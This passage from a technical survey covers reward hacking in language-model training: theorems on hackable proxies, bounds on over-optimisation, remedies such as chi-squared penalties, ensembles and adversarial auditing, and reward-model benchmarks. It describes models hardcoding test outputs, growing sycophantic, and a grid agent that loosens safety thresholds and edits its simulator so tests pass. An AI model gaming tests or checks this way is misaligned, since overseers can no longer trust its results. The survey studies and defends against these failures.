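In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that would be safe however far training went. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. With an unhackable proxy, raising the proxy reward could never lower the true reward.

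One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because the robot would rather clean the attic than the other two rooms together. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must commit to a fixed set of rooms, but hackable if it can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen 90% of the time earns 0.9 on average and is worth 1.8.

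Their main theorem generalises this. Suppose the available policies include every small adjustment to the probabilities of at least one policy (formally, they contain an open set). Then any unhackable proxy either gives all the policies the same reward or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. This holds because a policy's average reward is a sum of rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities. For a language model answering one prompt, two such sums rank all policies identically only if one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

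A proxy that ranks every response correctly can still give the worse of two policies a higher average reward. Suppose three responses are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy scores them 0, 1 and 3. A policy that gives the first response 60% of the time and the third 40% of the time has an average proxy reward of 1.2 but an average true value of only 0.8. A policy that always gives the second response averages 1 on both measures.

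The paper states that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim, which fails if the policies all lie on one line, as mixtures of the same two policies do. Along a line, average reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so any proxy that isn't constant ranks the policies either as the true reward does or in reverse.

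The theorem covers finite environments where the reward depends only on the current state and action, which includes generating text of limited length. But a language model may not satisfy the theorem's condition on policies. There are far more possible responses than the network has parameters, so it can't adjust each response's probability independently. Skalse and colleagues give examples of restricted sets of policies that allow useful unhackable proxies and of others that don't.

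A bigger limitation is that a hackable proxy may never cause harm, because training might not reach any pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently. Also, a score that is wrong by one part in a million is as hackable as a random one. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a guarantee without limits on optimisation, but it can't help a developer choose between two reward models.

### Correlation under the reference policy

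*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability too restrictive. It argues that a definition of reward hacking should distinguish reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true one, and should set a level of true reward below which the outcome counts as hacking. A definition can do both by calling a score a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the reference policy's responses, and calling optimisation of that proxy reward hacking if the true reward ends up lower than it was under the reference policy.

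This definition leads to a bound. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference policy's responses, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The proxy then equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an error $e$, which has variance 1 and no correlation with the true reward. If training raises the average proxy reward by $\hat g$ and the average true reward by $g$,

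$$\hat g = \rho\, g + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[e].$$

The average of $e$ was 0 before training. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, training can raise it to at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^{2}\right]$$

is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of drift. Rearranging gives

$$g \;\geq\; \frac{\hat g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho}.$$

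In the example with the rare bad response, the guaranteed gains for $\beta$ of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 are 0.65, 0.82, 0.09 and −2.9 standard deviations, and the actual gains are 0.74, 0.91, 0.09 and −2.9. The collapse is therefore visible in the bound even though the correlation is 0.99. At $\beta = 0.1$ the KL divergence is only 6.7 but $\chi^2$ is 955, because squaring the ratio gives far more weight to a response that has become hundreds of times as likely. Some methods penalise the chi-squared divergence for this reason.

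For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. If the proxy scores are normally distributed, the bound guarantees an improvement only when the correlation is above 0.42 for $n = 4$, 0.76 for $n = 16$ and 0.93 for $n = 100$. At lower correlations, quality need not fall, and with independent normal noise it never does.

The bound needs no assumption about the shape of the error, but its inputs are hard to measure. One input is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality among responses to the same prompt, and a sample can miss the rare errors that lower it. Long responses also make $\chi^2$ difficult to estimate, because a few very large probability ratios can dominate the average.

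### Qualities that the reward omits

A reward can be wrong about individual responses, but it can also omit a whole quality, as the medical rubrics did with conciseness. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this omission as a problem of limited resources.

Their example is a recommender system with four qualities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being.

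Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. Optimisation helps at first, because revenue and engagement can rise a lot with little loss of diversity and well-being. When all four reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. The proxy keeps rising after that, until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two are at 0. The total has then fallen to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

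Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any proxy that omits at least one quality eventually pushes the true value below any given level, if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Second, an omitted quality must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds if every quality has diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are met.

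Leaving an objective out of a reward can do much more harm than giving it the wrong weight. In the example, rewarding diversity and well-being at half their proper weight gives a total of 19.0, only 5% below the best. At a tenth of the proper weight the total is 15.5, and at zero it is 14.1. These figures depend on the shape of the constraint, and with linear trade-offs a small error in a weight could matter much more.

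Language-model training departs from this model in two ways. First, a policy may be far from any limit, so that training improves the listed and unlisted qualities together. Second, a KL penalty preserves unlisted qualities that are unrelated to the score. As the penalty weakens, the optimal policy's average for any quality changes in proportion to the covariance between that quality and the score among the policy's current responses. An unlisted quality therefore falls only while that covariance is negative. A developer can check the covariance by rating a sample of responses.

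Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy fits the prediction, since it became less concise and less accurate, and its rubrics neglected both qualities. If omitted qualities usually held steady through long training, the theoretical model would be a poor guide to language models. The theorem also assumes that the proxy is fixed and that the system can change whatever the proxy omits. If the system held the omitted qualities constant, every gain on a proxy that scored the others correctly would be real.

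### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much a designer would have to communicate to make a fixed reward safe for a very capable agent. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy reward exactly.

They define catastrophe using two robots that have no information about human preferences. A robot controlled by a random, untrained network falls over and does little harm. A highly capable robot that maximises a random reward could rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold $V^\dagger$ between the performance of these two robots.

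Under their conditions, an agent reaches the threshold only if the proxy contains at least this much information about the true reward:

$$I \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability $q$, and $v$ is the average true reward from optimising the best uninformed reward, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and the attainability $p$ is the largest of these chances. The environment may rule out any particular safe outcome, so the proxy has to cover roughly $1/p$ safe outcomes before one is likely to be available.

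With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $v = 0.01$, the KL term is 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so a safe proxy built from comparisons alone would need at least 2.3 million of them.

The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but couldn't list every such trick in advance.

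The bound depends heavily on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one blackout reveals nothing about another. In a second theorem, the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and $p$ is the attainability of a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that $p$ may still be tiny, but they argue this for the case where the outcomes in a group are all attainable or all unattainable together. If a broad group such as "the grid keeps running under its existing safety rules" is nearly always attainable, the bound shrinks to a few bits.

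The same is true when a language model answers a single prompt and the reward depends only on the text. The model can produce any text, so $p$ is 1 and the bound is again only a few bits. The result therefore matters more for agents acting in complicated environments than for most of the training described so far.

Limiting optimisation also changes the conclusion. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some level of optimisation together beat the best uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies aren't all equally good in practice. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is consistent with quality rising before it falls, but it doesn't identify the point at which a developer should stop optimising.

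Developers usually stop training early and then deploy the model with fixed parameters, so it no longer explicitly maximises the reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model might still behave as if it were maximising the reward.

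## Methods that limit over-optimisation

Stopping early requires no new algorithm, but a developer has to know when true quality has peaked, and the proxy reward doesn't show this. Other remedies restrict how far the policy moves, make the score more cautious, limit each reward in a combination, or update the score as the policy changes. (Rubric Dropout and the corrections for noisy verifiers, both described earlier, also work by changing the score.)

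### Limiting how far the policy moves

The usual way to limit over-optimisation is a KL penalty, which had much the same effect as stopping training early in Gao and colleagues' experiments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated that kind of experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, only a penalty of 0.2 kept the gold reward from falling, but it produced a clearly worse final policy than weaker penalties did.

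Part of the trouble is that a KL penalty charges little for making a rare response common. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore use the chi-squared divergence. In its simplest form, their objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\chi^2.$$

Let $w$ be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Apart from a constant, the marginal penalty for making that response more likely is $\beta \log w$ under KL and $\beta w$ under chi-squared. If a response has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy and the trained policy always produces it, the marginal penalty is $13.8\beta$ under KL and $1{,}000{,}000\beta$ under chi-squared.

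The best policy under the chi-squared penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left\{0,\; \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A higher score now raises the ratio in a straight line instead of exponentially. If scores span $R$ points, no response can become more than $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as before, whereas the KL limit is $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R/\beta = 10$, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

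The table applies both penalties to the earlier example, in which one response in 1,000 has a gold reward of −3 but a proxy reward of 2.

| $\beta$ | Bad responses, KL | Bad responses, chi-squared | Gold reward, KL | Gold reward, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 22.9% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 97.8% | 1.2% | −2.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 10.2% | −3.00 | 0.59 |

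The same $\beta$ isn't equally strict in the two columns, but chi-squared also has the higher peak, at 0.99 against 0.91, because it can remove the poor ordinary responses entirely before the bad, overrated one becomes common. At $\beta = 0.001$, though, the chi-squared policy produces only that overrated response.

The two penalties also protect only against errors that are rare in the reference policy's answers. If the reference policy already pads 30% of its answers, the trained policy can pad nearly all of its own by making padded answers only 3.3 times as likely, and neither penalty is large for a change of that size.

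Huang, Zhan and colleagues apply the idea without a separate reward model by changing one line of DPO, replacing $\log w$ with $w + \log w$. They keep the logarithm because DPO's derivation fails if a response's probability can reach zero. Their method, χPO, is guaranteed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the reward of any policy the developer wants to match, using a number of comparisons that grows as $C/\varepsilon^2$. Here $C$ is 1 plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. For DPO, the number depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce, even if the policy the developer wants to match is well covered.

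The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network can represent the ideal policy. Its constants grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best $\beta$ depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proposes a rival method, which looks for the policy that does best against an adversarially chosen reward model. In practice, the method adds an imitation loss to DPO. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that this method can fail unless the set of possible policies is convex, a condition that is unrealistic for language models.

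### Pessimistic selection

Best-of-n has no penalty to adjust, so $n$ has to control both how many good responses the system finds and how many errors it exposes itself to. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the cost of this. Suppose scores lie between 0 and $R$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference policy's responses. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, best-of-n falls short of a policy with coverage $C$ by at most

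$$\frac{R\,C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

With $R = 1$, $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.2 at $n = 100$ and 1 at $n = 10{,}000$, where it guarantees nothing. The best $n$ here is about 160, but it differs from prompt to prompt, and a developer can't calculate it without knowing the error.

Their alternative applies the chi-squared penalty while the system is choosing a response, without training the policy:

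1. Draw $n$ responses and score them.
2. Find the $\lambda$ for which $\max\{0, (r-\lambda)/\beta\}$ averages 1 over these responses.
3. Draw new responses one at a time, accept each with a probability proportional to that quantity, and return the first one accepted.

If the new method accepts none of $n$ new responses, it returns one more without checking. Suppose one response in a million has a serious flaw and the highest possible score. Best-of-$n$ with $n$ set to one million returns such a response 63% of the time. With $R/\beta = 10$, the new method returns one at most about 11 times in a million, however many responses it draws.

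In the example above, the shortfall drops from about 0.19 at the best $n$ to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C} = 0.03$, again ignoring constants. No method that uses only the samples, their probabilities and the scores can improve on that rate. In a test on GSM8K with an open reward model, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the new method's accuracy levelled off. The developer still has to choose $\beta$, and the ideal value again depends on the unknown error.

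### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can estimate the error by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, with different random seeds for the output layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The invented example below uses three reward models, and the last column shows the mean minus half the variance.

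| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate and brief | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B: poor, but one model overrates it | 0.5, 1.0, 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| C: padded, and every model overrates it | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

The mean puts B above A because a single large error can outweigh two sensible scores. The other two methods put A above B.

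These methods need scores in comparable units. As with the worst-group objective, the minimum is unaffected by any reward model whose arbitrary zero point makes all its scores higher than the others'. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the right size for the variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores.

With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, the two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation under best-of-n, even at 12,500 samples. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it. A single reward model had needed a penalty 20 times as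 large.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles of reward models didn't prevent, because all the members made similar mistakes. When every member learns from comparisons in which longer answers usually win, their agreement that a long answer is good is weak evidence that it is.

The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in fine-tuning. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalised better, which fits Christian and colleagues' later finding that reward models inherit values from their base models. But separate pretraining is expensive, and the members are still trained on the same preference data.

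Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which members share one network and differ only in their output layers or in small sets of added parameters (LoRA adapters). One comparison found the LoRA version more effective against reward hacking, perhaps because members that share less of the network can make more varied errors.

One experiment supports the objection that ensemble members can share errors. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on coding tasks where it could see the unit tests and cheat, for instance by hardcoding the expected outputs. The model gamed the tests 56.9% of the time after ordinary PPO, 43.7% with a KL penalty and 40.6% with an ensemble. Retraining the reward model on examples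 where ensemble members disagreed lowered the figure only to 36.4%, which the researchers attribute to biases that the members shared. The ensemble averaged its members' scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well using the minimum score would have worked.

### Limiting each reward in a combination

When a developer combines several rewards, each may stop tracking quality at a different point. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed finding these points and holding training there. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the procedure and uses it as a baseline with one reward model.

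The developer first trains policies with no KL penalty and plots the gold reward against the proxy. The proxy reward at the peak becomes the target $\theta_i$ for reward $i$. A second training run then keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference while bringing each reward to its target:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \geq 0}\; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\mathbb{E}[r_i] - \theta_i\big).$$

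The weights adjust themselves as in the earlier limit on harm, so training stops pushing a reward once it passes its target.

A target that is right for one reward alone can be wrong in combination. Suppose one reward measures detail, $a$, and another measures the use of examples, $b$. Both improve an answer up to a point, but both also make it longer. Let true quality be

$$Q = 8a + 8b - a^2 - b^2 - ab,$$

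where the last term is the burden of reading an answer that is both detailed and full of examples. With no examples, the best level of detail is 4, and quality is 16. By symmetry, the best level of examples on their own is also 4. Training both rewards to 4 leaves quality at 16, so the second reward has gained nothing. The best combination is about 2.7 of each, which gives a quality of 21.3.

The developer therefore has to look for the peak with all the rewards active. Trying five levels of each of three rewards would mean testing 125 combinations, each with its own gold evaluation. The targets can also become outdated when the prompts, the base model or any one reward changes. Like the limit on harm, a target for the average doesn't control what happens on each prompt.

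### New labels from the current policy

Unlike the remedies described so far, relabelling gives the reward model new information. People compare responses from the current policy, the developer retrains the reward model on their choices, and policy training continues until the next round. If the policy has started padding its answers, the new comparisons will include padded answers that people rejected. However, each round requires new labels and another training run, and it can correct only the errors that appear in the sampled responses.

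Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which responses are worth labelling when the budget is small. Their regret bound, given earlier for the reference policy, holds for labels drawn from any distribution $\rho$ that includes every response the reference policy can produce:

$$\text{regret} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\; C(\rho)\; \mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(\text{remaining error}).$$

The coverage factor $C(\rho)$ now compares probabilities after training with those under $\rho$. In the earlier example, 500 samples from the starting policy could easily not include the rare bad response, whereas a trial policy trained against the uncorrected score with $\beta = 0.1$ produces it almost every time.

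Labelling the trial policy's responses is therefore a good start, but if the judge overrates several kinds of bad response, the trial policy may mostly produce the most overrated kind. Envelope sampling also covers the others. For each response, it takes the highest probability that training could give it under any plausible correction of the judge, then rescales these values to add up to 1. This choice of $\rho$ minimises the worst-case coverage factor. If $\pi_j$ is the trial policy and $\sigma$ is how far a correction could change the response's score, the value before rescaling is

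$$\bar\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_j(y)}{\pi_j(y) + \big(1-\pi_j(y)\big)\,e^{-\sigma/\beta}}.$$

With $\sigma/\beta = 3$, the probability of a common response rises from 50% to 95%, which is less than double, while that of a rare response rises about 20-fold, from 0.1% to 2%. The system samples from the trial policy and rejects common responses more often than rare ones. The developer then has the remaining responses labelled, corrects the judge and trains again from the original model.

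The team tested this on notes summarising conversations between doctors and patients. A small language model graded each note's completeness using a rubric that rewarded recorded vital signs, so the policy could score well by inventing them. A stronger language model labelled eight notes, and another used the labels to rewrite the rubric.

| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
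|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, though quality barely rose above its starting level. In a second test, the judge favoured answers that agreed with a user's mistaken belief. The policy was wrong on 3.1% of questions before training and would be wrong on 37.7% after optimisation against the uncorrected judge. With 256 labels, the error rate stayed above 33% when the labels came from the original policy and fell to 2.1% when they came from the envelope.

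The theory assumes the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which a developer usually can't check. The clinical test also used a language model instead of physicians as the reference, so a fault that both models missed would have gone unnoticed.

### Reward models that read the policy's hidden states

Huang and colleagues, who described the policy that kept apologising, try to update the reward model without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a response. An added attention layer combines these with the reward model's own representation of the text and gives the hidden states more weight as training goes on.

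After each policy update, R2M treats the highest-scoring response in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It trains only the attention layer and the output layer, which keeps the extra computation small. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores within a group.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and RLOO, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the output layer, without the hidden states, gave 31.0%. The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%, so the hidden states appear to contain useful information.

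The reward model learns from its own rankings, which can strengthen its errors. If it wrongly scores an apologetic answer highest, that answer becomes the "preferred" example. Huang and colleagues argue that random noise cancels out on average when the loss widens the gaps, but a consistent bias doesn't. They didn't track a gold reward during training, so the better benchmark results are only indirect evidence of less over-optimisation.

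### Adversarial auditing

Beigi and colleagues look for exploits before the main training run. They train a policy, the hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. They also train a classifier, the auditor, to recognise the hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The hacker also earns reward for avoiding detection, so both improve together.

The auditor needs examples of good and exploitative responses. The good ones are preferred responses from the existing preference data, which the team checked against measures of success for each task. The exploits are responses from the hacker that meet two conditions. They score well above the preferred response, and the change in activations from the rejected response to the exploit points away from the direction that separates the preferred response from the rejected one.

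During the main run, the auditor's estimate $A$ of the probability that a response is genuine scales down its reward:

$$r_{\text{gated}} = r \cdot A^{\gamma}.$$

In a test on high-scoring responses, the reward model gave genuine answers an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89. The auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, a response with these average values would receive 0.72 if genuine and 0.04 if an exploit. The formula works only if rewards are positive, since multiplying a reward of −4 by a small positive number would raise it.

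The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on sycophancy. *InfoRM* (2024) is a reward model trained to discard information irrelevant to human preferences.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| Averaged ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 |
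| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 |

The auditor was the only method that removed most of the added sycophancy while keeping nearly all the gain in helpfulness. On the coding tasks, it cut gaming to 18.4%, still far above the 3.8% before training.

An auditor can miss exploits unlike those in its training data. Auditors transferred well between sycophancy and excessive length, but transfer to or from code gaming was only slightly better than chance. The method also can't detect faults in the preference data. If labellers preferred persuasive errors, the auditor would learn to treat those errors as genuine quality.

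### What each update costs

| Method | New labels | What has to be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | A batch in every round | Labellers' judgement of the current policy's responses |
| Envelope sampling | 8 in the clinical test, up to 256 in the sycophancy test | A better judge for the selected responses, and a current judge that is roughly right |
| R2M | None | The reward model's own choice of best and worst responses |
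| Adversarial auditing | No new comparisons, but checks on the good examples | The existing preferences and the task measures |

The number of labels matters less than whether they reflect better judgement than the reward model's. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model's training than before, so relabelling with the same people under the same time limits could reinforce the problem. A small budget may do more good if it is spent on experts with enough time to check the answers properly, especially if those answers are chosen by envelope sampling.

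## How reward models are tested, and what the tests predict

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which are pairs of responses that people have judged but that were not used in training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark of this kind, covers chat, reasoning and safety, and has one chosen and one rejected response for each prompt.

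### Equal accuracy, different choices

Suppose six responses to a prompt have true qualities from 1 to 6, and two reward models score them as follows.

| True quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Score from model B | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Two reward models score the same six responses, which form 15 pairs. Each model orders four pairs wrongly, so both are 73% accurate. Model A's errors are all between ordinary responses, so best-of-6 with its scores picks the best response. Model B's errors all come from scoring one poor response too high, and best-of-6 picks that response.

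With best-of-2, A and B perform similarly, choosing responses with an average quality of 4.3 and 4.0 respectively. The highest-scoring responses matter more as $n$ grows, but random test pairs rarely include them. Among 100 responses, only 2% of pairs contain the one with the highest score.

*RMGAP* (2026) therefore also reports best-of-n accuracy, which counts a prompt as correct only if the preferred response outscores every alternative. Model A would pass on this prompt and model B would fail. A third measure in the benchmark checks whether the ranking stays the same when someone rephrases the prompt.

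### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model was used in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. They measured each proxy's accuracy on *RewardBench*, then optimised the Llama model against it using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. They divided the resulting gain in gold reward by the gain from optimising against the gold reward directly.

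Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The team also averaged the reciprocal of the most accurate proxy's policy rank among the nine. This average would be 1 if that policy always came first, 0.5 if it always came second, and 0.31 if the proxy were chosen at random. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, so accuracy is better for narrowing the choice to a few proxies than for identifying the best one.

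If a reward model's errors were independent normal noise, accuracy would be enough. The share of any gain in proxy reward that is a real gain in quality would then be

$$\cos^2(\pi a),$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. (The paper solves this relationship numerically, but it has this exact form.) An accuracy of 60% would make about 10% of the gain real, 75% would make half of it real, and 90% would make 90% of it real. The experiments departed from this curve. With one choice of gold model, the gold reward hardly fell under best-of-n, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy, which independent normal noise can't cause.

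Wen, Lou and colleagues then changed the test set to see what would improve the prediction. Using responses from the model they were about to optimise didn't reliably help, since the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the responses mattered more. Pairs of a middling and a poor response predicted best-of-n results best, while pairs of an excellent and a middling response worked better for PPO, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-quality responses.

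Using different prompts made the test a weaker predictor of PPO results, and the prediction got steadily worse as the team rewrote more prompts. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations from about 0.64 to at most 0.69, an increase within the margin of error. When the number of comparisons to label was fixed, the extra responses helped for best-of-n but helped little for PPO. Calibration, which measures whether predicted preference probabilities match actual ones, was almost unrelated to the outcome.

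These reward models shared a base model and differed only in how many training labels were wrong. A bias common to all ten, such as scoring long answers too highly, would also have been in the gold reward, so it would not have counted as an error. The correlations could be lower for a reward model with biases that people don't share.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the standard test harder by giving most prompts one right response and three wrong ones. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions people had asked chatbots, which reduces the risk that a reward model has trained on them. Five of the six tasks cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter "u"), mathematics, safety and staying on topic.

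The sixth, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This tests the spacing of the scores as well as their order. A reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would train a policy to keep answering "red", even though both answers are right.

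Scores were about 20 points lower on average than on the first version of the benchmark. The highest overall score was 84.1, and the highest on precise instructions was only 66.3. Some of the drop comes from the format. A reward model that scores the correct response above a single wrong one 90% of the time would score it above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent.

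RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-n performance well. The team used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model that had been through only the first stage of post-training. They picked this relatively weak model because stronger ones gave too many correct responses for the choice to matter much. Average results on seven other benchmarks had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

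For PPO, Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model against 17 reward models and recorded the best checkpoint for each. The Tulu model's average score before training was 54.1. The two right-hand columns use different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within each column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built from Tulu models, similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
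| 3 built from Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 built from Tulu, different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built from Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very poor reward models but couldn't rank the decent ones, whose policies all finished within 1.2 points of one another. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy, and a weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap.

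Tulu and Llama Instruct were trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their post-training. The experiment therefore shows that even a mismatch within one model family can matter. It doesn't cover mismatches between families, because the team used only reward models that divide text into tokens the same way as the policy.

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to this difference in lineage, but they don't establish how it causes them. The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among the Tulu model's own responses, so they could evidently rank what the policy wrote at the start. They may have ranked its later responses badly. Or their scores may have varied too little, which makes no difference to best-of-n but which Razin and colleagues found slows reinforcement learning. Either way, Malik and colleagues advise applying a high-scoring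 reward model's recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Other benchmarks are unlikely to predict PPO results better than RewardBench 2 does. Across the 17 reward models, scores on three other benchmarks correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.89 to 0.97 and failed to predict PPO results in the same way.

### Human votes after training

Those experiments evaluated trained policies on benchmarks, whereas Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine well-known reward models each scored the responses. For each reward model, the team turned the scores into preference pairs and trained a copy of the Llama model on them with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the nine copies without knowing which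 model was which.

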